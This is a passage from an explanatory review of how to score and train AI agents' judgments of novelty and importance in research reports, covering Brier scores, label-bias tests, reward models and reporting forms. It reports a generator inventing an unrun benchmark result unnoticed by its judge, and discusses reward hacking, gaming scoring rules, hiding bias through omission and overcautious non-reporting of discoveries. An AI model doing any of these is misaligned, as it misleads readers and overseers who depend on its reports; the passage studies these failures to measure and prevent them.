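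One solution is to judge later whether the changes were appropriate. *18F-fluorocholine PET/CT in patients with occult biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer* (Gillebert, Huchet and colleagues, 2018) reports that a different scan changed the treatment plans of 100 of 179 patients. An independent assessor then reviewed at least six months of follow-up data and judged 89 of the changes appropriate. Researchers could likewise record what a reader intends to do before and after reading an agent's report, then assess any change later. The later assessment is essential because an exaggerated report can also change decisions.

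### Scoring the agent's estimates

Once researchers have right answers, they can score an agent's probabilities with the Brier score. For each finding, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding is new and 0 if it isn't, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

N is the number of findings, and Σ means the sum over all of them. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The table shows the scores of three agents on the same ten findings, six of which are new.

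| The agent's estimates | Total for six new findings | Total for four known findings | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every finding | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every finding | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the new ones, 10% for the known ones | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.01 |

An agent that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate new findings from known ones. An agent that always says 90% doesn't either, and its overconfidence worsens its score by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The agent that does separate them scores far better than both, even though it is slightly too cautious.

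Brier scores from different fields aren't directly comparable. If only one finding in ten were new, an agent could score 0.09 by giving every finding a 10% chance of being new, even if it couldn't tell new findings from old ones. Researchers should compare an agent's score with the score it would have got by always stating the true share of new findings.

Importance is harder to score. If an agent rates a finding 8 out of 10 for importance, nothing that happens later can show that the rating should have been 6. The agent needs a scale with a stated meaning, such as the expected improvement in a particular decision. In the supplier example, the court filing was worth $30,000 to the buyer and the confidential memo was worth nothing. An agent that estimated $25,000 for the filing and $10,000 for the memo would have undervalued the filing by $5,000 and overvalued the memo by $10,000. If the amounts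 are hard to calculate, the agent can state the probability that a finding will change the reader's decision, and researchers can evaluate that probability with the Brier score.

The importance of a scientific finding might be measured by the probability that specialists would accept it for a particular journal, or that another laboratory will use it within two years. These definitions are imperfect, but they let researchers discover when an agent was wrong.

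### A matched-label test for agents

The four-version design suggested earlier for intelligence analysts could also be used to test agents. All four versions would present the same finding, with the same source reliability, but they would differ in whether they labeled it public or secret and easy or hard to obtain.

The researchers would assign the labels at random and tell the agent they had done so. They would show the agent each version in a separate conversation, since an agent that saw all four together could easily notice that only the labels differed. The labels should be about the same length, because GPT-4o sometimes preferred a product just because its description had an extra sentence.

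Suppose the agent estimates the probability, in percent, that each finding would change a buyer's decision. These are invented averages over many findings.

| | Easy to obtain | Hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 40 | 44 |
| Secret | 46 | 58 |

Each main effect is a difference between averages:

- Effect of secrecy = (secret easy + secret hard)/2 − (public easy + public hard)/2 = (46 + 58)/2 − (40 + 44)/2 = 10 points.
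- Effect of difficulty = (public hard + secret hard)/2 − (public easy + secret easy)/2 = (44 + 58)/2 − (40 + 46)/2 = 8 points.
- Interaction = (secret hard − public hard) − (secret easy − public easy) = (58 − 44) − (46 − 40) = 8 points.

The interaction means that secrecy adds 8 points more when a finding was hard to obtain than when it was easy. If the interaction were zero, the effects of the two labels would add up. All three effects should be zero here because the agent knows that the labels are random, so the researchers don't need to know how likely each finding really is to change the decision.

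To test whether the agent also makes reasonable use of an informative label, the researchers could add a second set of trials based on the archive of 1,000 intelligence reports described earlier. The agent would learn how officials had assigned the labels but not whether a report's source was reliable. Its estimate of a report's accuracy should then be 70% for a secret report and 53% for a public one, a gap of 17 points. In the first set of trials, the estimate shouldn't depend on the label. The table gives some possible results.

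| Gap with random labels | Gap with informative labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | The agent uses the label correctly |
| 0 | 30 | It gives an informative label too much weight |
| 10 | 17 | It is influenced by a label that it knows to be meaningless |
| 0 | 0 | It ignores useful information |

Researchers can't replace this test by asking the agent to explain its ratings. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), two LLM judges preferred answers labelled as written by a person, but their explanations almost never mentioned the label. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a model can identify a relevant cue and how much the cue changes its choice. Researchers could check in a separate conversation whether the agent understands that the labels are random. If it doesn't, a gap in its ratings may reflect a misunderstanding rather than a preference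 for secrets.

Real documents are harder to use, because secret and public ones differ in content. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by shuffling labels among items of the same type, such as email addresses or instructions. Its measure of how much agents relied on invalid information was 34.1% with the real labels and 30.1% with the shuffled ones, so most of the original figure did not depend on the labels being correct.

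### How many findings and which models?

The number of findings needed depends on how much the ratings vary. If each average rating of a finding has a random error with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 125 findings would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect of secrecy at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 3-point interaction would require about 500 findings, because an interaction combines the errors of four ratings without averaging them. If the effect also varies between findings, researchers would need more.

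Testing the same finding hundreds of times gives a precise answer about that finding, but not about others. In the experiment by Germani and Spitale, naming a Chinese author lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points on average, but by 24 points on international relations. A test that used findings from only one subject could give a badly wrong estimate of the size of the effect.

The findings also need to leave room for ratings to rise or fall. Confidential labels had no such room in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, but a label that permitted sharing raised the share of trials in which Claude Sonnet 5 passed on information from 12.5% to 92.5%. Similarly, a test of whether secrecy raises ratings can't detect an increase if the agent already gives every finding the maximum.

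Researchers should report results for each model separately. If secrecy raised one model's ratings by 10 points and lowered another's by 10, the average effect would be zero even though both models were biased. Researchers should also try several wordings of the question, because in tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, small changes in wording affected models' judgments of novelty in opposite directions.

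Models may also have read about the secrecy heuristic during training. A model that recognised the design of a published experiment might give the approved answer in the test but still favour secrets in ordinary work. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new findings for the test, keeping them private and hiding the comparison inside a realistic task. They can also include models trained before the experiment was published, as Zhong and colleagues did with two older models. Sternlicht and colleagues used reviews that appeared after their judges were trained, and their method can produce a new test after each conference. Telling the agent that the labels are random may reveal the purpose of the test, so some trials should leave this out. Any effect in those trials, however, could be a reasonable use of the label.

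### Counting what the agent leaves out

All these scores cover only findings that the agent has rated, but an agent writing a report can leave findings out, which can hide a bias completely. For example, an agent might rate four public findings at 80, 60, 40 and 20, rate the same findings 10 points higher if they were secret, and report only those it rates at 50 or more. It would then report two findings if they were public and three if they were secret, and the average reported rating would be 70 in both cases.

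| | Ratings of all four | Ratings in the report | Average in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 80, 60 | 70 |
| Secret | 90, 70, 50, 30 | 90, 70, 50 | 70 |

The agent reports three findings if they are secret but only two if they are public. Comparing only the ratings of reported findings would miss this bias, because those ratings show no effect of secrecy. Researchers should therefore record how often the secret and public versions of each finding appear in the report, and separately ask the agent to rate every finding, including those it left out.

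*LaunderBench* (2026) tests how research agents handle claims with weak sources. Judges first check whether the agent's report omits the claim. If the claim is present, they decide whether the report refutes it, identifies the weakness of its source, expresses doubt or presents it as fact. Counting omissions separately helps because an agent could avoid presenting weak claims as fact by leaving out every claim, including the useful ones.

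If researchers don't know in advance what an agent might find, they can sample what it discarded. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 documents and reports findings from 20. Reviewers read a random 100 of the other 980, without knowing that the agent rejected them, and decide that three contained something worth reporting. The best estimate is that the agent left out about 29 such documents, more than the 20 it reported. But with only three cases in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 83.

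This method can't detect findings in documents the agent never opened. Researchers can measure these omissions by planting findings of known value in the files before the search and counting how many appear in the report. However, planted findings may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

Failed attempts can also be missing from the record, as with Tao's list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this by reporting every result on their benchmark. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models they tested solved none.

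## What improves these judgments?

Researchers can use right answers to train better judges as well as to score existing ones. Training models on scientists' preferences or on citations makes them better at predicting those outcomes. Changes to the process, such as checking each claim separately against earlier work, also produce better reports. But these experiments used research ideas and other people's papers, and none tested whether an agent became more accurate about its own findings.

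### Training on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues used their survey to train a reward model, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open language model. Each scientist had rated five hypotheses, so the researchers ranked them and trained the model on the four pairs of neighbours in each ranking. When they added the other six pairs, the model memorised its training data, ordering about 90% of the training pairs correctly but fewer than 60% of new ones.

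The model gives each hypothesis a score for novelty and separate scores for feasibility and probability. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a scientist would rate A above B:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the probability that the scientist prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also added a margin proportional to the gap between the scientist's two ratings. The usual form of this method subtracts the margin from the difference in scores, so a margin of 0.5 would lower the probability used in training from 73% to 62%. Because the margin grows with the rating gap, the model learns to separate a 9 from a 2 by more than it separates a 6 from a 5.

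The table shows how often several judges ordered new pairs correctly. The last two rows show versions of the new model trained and tested within one field, while the other rows cover all fields.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, an existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis alone | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
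| New reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Bao and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 27% over the strongest existing judges, or about 14 percentage points on Skywork's average of 52%. The advantage over o4-mini's direct comparisons is much smaller. A version of the reward model trained on all fields together got 62% to 63% on novelty, compared with o4-mini's 61%. But the reward model scores each hypothesis separately, so the order of a pair can't affect its answer, as it could in the direct comparisons.

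The new model's results are mostly above the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers were judging papers, so the comparison is rough. The model also learned the preferences of scientists who knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and it can't search for earlier work. It predicts whether a scientist will call a hypothesis novel, which may differ from whether the hypothesis is new to the published literature.

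Novelty was also a poor guide to other qualities. Versions of the model trained only on novelty ranked hypotheses correctly by feasibility just 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. An agent that used such a model to choose which ideas to highlight would tend to favor ones that are hard to carry out.

### Training on citations

Citations are less expensive to collect than surveys because they already exist for millions of papers. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair having significantly more citations than the other. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

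The model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, then makes several attempts at reasoning to a choice. A correct choice gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes above-average attempts more likely in future. For example, if two of four attempts are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are right, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

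The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, the most accurate model they trained.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
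| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model had apparently learned something more general than which papers were popular before 2025. Gains of 8 to 12 points also remained when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic, or papers on closely matched topics. However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so the training mainly brought a smaller, open model up to GPT-5.4's level.

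Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, objected that choosing between two papers with different aims may reward a popular topic instead of a good idea. They used a language model to extract the goal and the idea, but not the results, from computer-science papers. They then trained a model to predict one of five impact levels, ranging from about 0.3 citations a year or fewer to 40 or more.

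Because the levels are ordered, the model estimates the chance that an idea is above the lowest level, then the chance that it is above the second level if it is above the lowest, and so on. If the four estimates are 90%, 80%, 50% and 30%, the chance that the idea is at the highest level is their product, about 11%.

The trained model chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, which had no training on the task. The trained model was within one level 90.6% of the time, although always choosing the middle level would achieve 62%. The test papers came from the same years as the training papers, so the model could have done well partly by learning which topics were popular.

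Citations are also an incomplete measure of value. Unusual work is slow to collect them, a mistaken paper can collect many, and the count depends on a paper's visibility and its field's citation habits. In the supplier example, the court filing would have no citations, but it saved the buyer $30,000. A judge trained on citations may help an agent choose a research topic, but citations give it no information about what a particular reader is about to do.

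### Learning to please the scorer

Both teams then used their judges to train models that generate ideas. Tong and colleagues had a model propose a group of follow-up ideas for a paper and had the judge compare every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

A panel of three other language models preferred the trained 30B generator's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the generator with a judge that had never been trained on citations, it still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. The generator may have learned to write better proposals, or just proposals that language models like. Nobody carried out the ideas, so we can't tell which.

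Kale and colleagues first trained their generator to imitate published ideas, then rewarded it for ideas with a high predicted impact. Three evaluators decided whether each new idea was impactful compared with the published idea for the same goal. The table gives the share they judged impactful.

| Evaluator | Original model | After imitation | After rewards for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 27% | 51% |
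| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 5% | 20% |

All three evaluators agreed that the rewards helped, but they disagreed so much about how many ideas were impactful that the percentages mean little by themselves.

One of the successful ideas was a design for detecting fake faces from colour, infrared and depth images. The generator wrote that the design achieved state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, though it had run no experiments. In its explanation, the evaluator praised the technical detail and didn't mention the invented result. This is only one example, and the model may have learned to make such claims by imitating published papers. Still, feedback from a judge that can't check results won't correct a generator that invents them.

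A judge's random errors can inflate a generator's scores even when the generator isn't misleading the judge, because the idea with the highest predicted impact is often one that the judge has overestimated. Kale and colleagues trained the judge and the generator on separate sets of papers, which limits the benefit of memorising particular examples but doesn't remove biases that the judge applies to every paper. To remove those biases, developers need occasional checks by people or by experiment, and they should keep the results out of the generator's training.

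### Prompts and hidden judgments

Rewording the instructions has helped much less than training. Encouraging judges to use extreme scores widened the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the 9-point scale. Bao and colleagues also gave each judge a scientist's own ideas and told it to play that scientist. This helped in most settings, but not significantly for the judge with web search, whose novelty ratings became less accurate. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies in their summaries made broad claims more common.

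Schopf and colleagues tried to get around the model's cautious answers by reading a judgment from its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Their method has three steps:

1. The model reasons about an idea's novelty, using descriptions of the five categories in words and no numerical scores.
2. When the reasoning ends, a simple classifier reads the final layer's hidden state and predicts a category. The researchers train only this classifier and leave the language model unchanged.
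3. The program adds the predicted category to the model's text, and the model writes a justification for it.

Across nine open models, the method beat the best alternative for each model by an average of 22.3% in relative terms. Its average score was, by coincidence, also about 22.3 out of 100 on the measure that weights every category equally. These alternatives must therefore have averaged about 18, so the method added roughly 4 points. Picking categories at random would score up to 20, so the improved judgments were still poor.

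The method recognised some ideas at the extremes, which most prompted models had missed entirely. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, did well on ideas with no novelty, but the three Qwen3 models never correctly identified one.

Schopf and colleagues think the models form a better judgment while reasoning than they express in their scores, but some of the results make this less certain. When the classifier read the hidden state at the start of the reasoning, it already averaged about 20, so the reasoning added only 2 points. The researchers also compared several points at which to read the hidden state, using the same test ideas they used to report the final scores. The end of the reasoning did best on average, but picking the best point on those same ideas could account for part of its lead. Outside researchers also can't use the method on models whose developers keep the hidden states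 private.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The judges described so far learn to choose a winner or a category. A probability that a finding is new would often help an agent's reader more, and developers can reward an agent for stating that probability honestly.

Suppose the agent believes that a finding has probability p of being new but states q. If the training penalty is the Brier score, the penalty it should expect is:

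p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the agent is. The second is zero when the agent reports what it believes and grows as its report moves away from that belief in either direction. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score.

Some natural-looking rewards aren't proper, meaning that an agent can expect a higher reward for misreporting its confidence. For example, a developer might ask an agent for the probability q that its finding is new, then give it a reward of q if the finding is new and 1 − q if it isn't. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 would expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for reporting 0.6, but 0.6 for reporting 1. An agent trained on this reward would learn to report certainty whenever it thinks a finding is probably new.

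Researchers have used proper scoring rules to train language models on factual questions, where the right answers are known. Training them to judge novelty is harder, because labels from a search that misses sources would teach the agent to be overconfident that its findings are new. The disguised papers that Liu and colleagues used to test novelty checks would make better training material, because the right answer is known for each pool of earlier papers.

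Even with perfect labels, an agent's probabilities may be wrong in a different setting. Suppose half of the training examples are novel, and the agent learns to say 80% when it sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of novelty. In a crowded field where only 10% of candidates are novel, the same evidence should lead it to say 31%. Developers would need to recalibrate the agent on examples from the field where people will use it, or tell it how common novel findings are there.

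### Checking one claim at a time

Developers can also improve the search that a novelty judgment depends on. In *NoveltyAgent*, Hou, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that divides a paper into separate claims of novelty. For each claim, one agent writes several search queries, and the system searches the full text of up to 200 papers for earlier work. Another agent describes what the claim shares with that work and what remains new. A third agent combines the results into a report. A checker then compares every sentence about another paper with that paper's text, and an editor corrects the mistakes.

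The researchers tested NoveltyAgent on 50 conference submissions and had a language model score its reports by answering 69 yes-or-no questions. NoveltyAgent scored 9.33 out of 10 overall, compared with 8.47 for GPT-5 with its deep research tool. Removing the claim-by-claim analysis lowered the completeness score from 9.67 to 8.83. Removing the final check had a smaller effect, lowering citation accuracy from 93.7% to 89.9%.

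These scores measure the quality of the reports, but they don't establish that the verdicts on novelty were right, because the checklist included no independently verified answers. The comparison may also favour NoveltyAgent, since the scoring model consulted the same collection of papers that NoveltyAgent had searched. NoveltyAgent also came first in a human evaluation of eight papers, scoring 4.43 out of 5 against 4.00 for GPT-5. Reviewers found both systems' reports somewhat long and repetitive.

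The choice of papers is a more serious weakness. NoveltyAgent searches only the works that the submission cites and the works that those cite, so it can't find a source that all of them overlooked. A citation network is least reliable when a document borrows methods without naming their sources, as the AI-written documents that Gupta and Pruthi studied did. A better system would also run an open search, preferably using terms that the agent making the claim didn't choose.

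### A form for each finding

A prior-work check helps the reader only if the report includes its result. One way to ensure this is to fill in a short form for every finding, with separate fields for its source, credibility, novelty and effect on the decision. The table shows this form filled in for the two documents from the supplier example.

| Field | Court filing | Confidential memo |
|---|---|---|
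| Source | Public court record | Supplier's private files |
| Credibility | Authentic, and names the right company | Authentic, and written by a manager |
| Novelty | New to the buyer, but already public | New to the buyer, and no public copy found |
| Effect on the decision | Chance of failure rises from 20% to 50%, so don't sign | Chance of failure rises from 20% to 23%, so still sign |

With this form, the agent records the memo's secrecy under source and novelty, and has to justify the memo's importance separately. The agent should also record where it searched, so that it doesn't report "no public copy found" as "previously unknown" in the summary.

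US intelligence agencies have used a similar approach since 2007. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and address what the analysis means for its readers. The director approved the standards again in June 2023 (ODNI, *IC Analytic Standards*).

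Intelligence analysts must state whether a judgment is consistent with earlier published analysis, changes it or covers a topic for the first time, which is the nearest equivalent to a novelty field. If the judgment has changed, they must also explain what new information or reasoning led to the change. These requirements would have helped readers of the President's Daily Brief tell new evidence from repetition. But a judgment can be new to an agency's publications and still be familiar to a reader who has seen it in a newspaper.

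ICD 203 also gives standard words for ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, for example, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. These ranges can be too wide for a particular decision. The supplier's buyer should sign if the chance of failure is 25% but not if it is 40%, and both count as "unlikely". A form for agents should therefore include the probability as a number and the decision it supports.

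The directive requires analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, but it doesn't define levels of confidence. The National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently as a result. An agent's form would have the same problem if it didn't define "high novelty" or "major importance."

### Can people apply such standards consistently?

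Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether people agree when they use ICD 203 to grade reports. Postgraduate students graded reports about invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of the official scoring guide. The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

In the first experiment, 41 students read the guide but had no training, and the reliability of the average of three raters was only 0.29. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in small groups and agreeing on the result. Reliability rose to 0.61, and the correlation between the students' grades and those of experienced evaluators rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

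The training probably helped, but these estimates are very uncertain because the second reliability figure comes from just ten reports. The students still disagreed about some of the most important criteria, including the description of sources and the quality of the logic.

A larger experiment shows more clearly how many raters are needed. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) trained 15 raters for two hours and had each grade the same 64 reports. One rater's grades had a reliability of 0.37, the average of three raters' grades 0.61, and the average of all 15 about 0.90. A standard formula predicts this kind of improvement. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.63 for three raters here.

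The formula assumes that the raters make separate errors, so averaging the grades of three copies of one language model could help much less.

Dropping an unsuitable criterion improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Three raters' reliability rose to 0.76 without the criterion on charts and other visual information. An agent's form should therefore leave out vague or irrelevant fields, which can make the overall assessment worse.

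Raters also complained that the guide rewarded box-ticking. A report could earn marks for putting its assumptions under a separate heading even if they were poor, and one rater described a report that scored highly without answering the question. An agent could learn to fill in a form just as superficially. Developers should check a sample of entries against the original documents, as NoveltyAgent's checker does for citations.

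Both experiments left out the criterion on changes from earlier analysis, because the invented problems had no earlier analysis. That criterion is the part of ICD 203 closest to novelty, so the experiments do not show whether people can grade it consistently. They also did not test whether reports that follow the standards are more accurate.

### Too cautious to report a discovery

Any method that penalises exaggeration may also discourage an agent from reporting a real discovery. The raters in the 2019 experiment noticed a similar problem: a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it, and a lower grade for explaining it incorrectly. Marcoci and colleagues worried that such grading would encourage analysts to avoid appropriate risks. ICD 203 itself tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, but a scoring guide may still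 reward that avoidance.

A proper scoring rule can have the same effect if the agent chooses which findings to report. An honest agent expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 for a finding with a 50% chance of being new, but only about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. If developers average the penalty over reported findings, the agent can improve its score by reporting familiar facts and correctly calling them old. To prevent this, developers should score the agent's probabilities for every candidate it examined, reported or not.

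Developers also need to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real discovery. Suppose a real discovery gains the reader 10 units and a false alarm loses them 1 unit in checking time. If a candidate has probability p of being real, reporting it is worthwhile when 10p is greater than 1 − p, so when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the training reward instead penalizes a false alarm as much as it rewards a discovery, the agent will report only candidates with a probability above 50%.

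If 100 candidates each have a 20% chance of being real, the second agent would report none of them and make no false claims. Reporting all of them would produce about 20 discoveries and 80 false alarms, a net gain of 120 units. The agent could list the candidates as leads, each with a 20% chance of being real, and keep the headline for a better-established finding.

Some models understate novelty, as GPT-6 Astra did in Zyskind's test. Training that model to hedge more would make its reports less accurate. Developers should therefore measure both overstatement and understatement in a model before deciding which to penalise more heavily.
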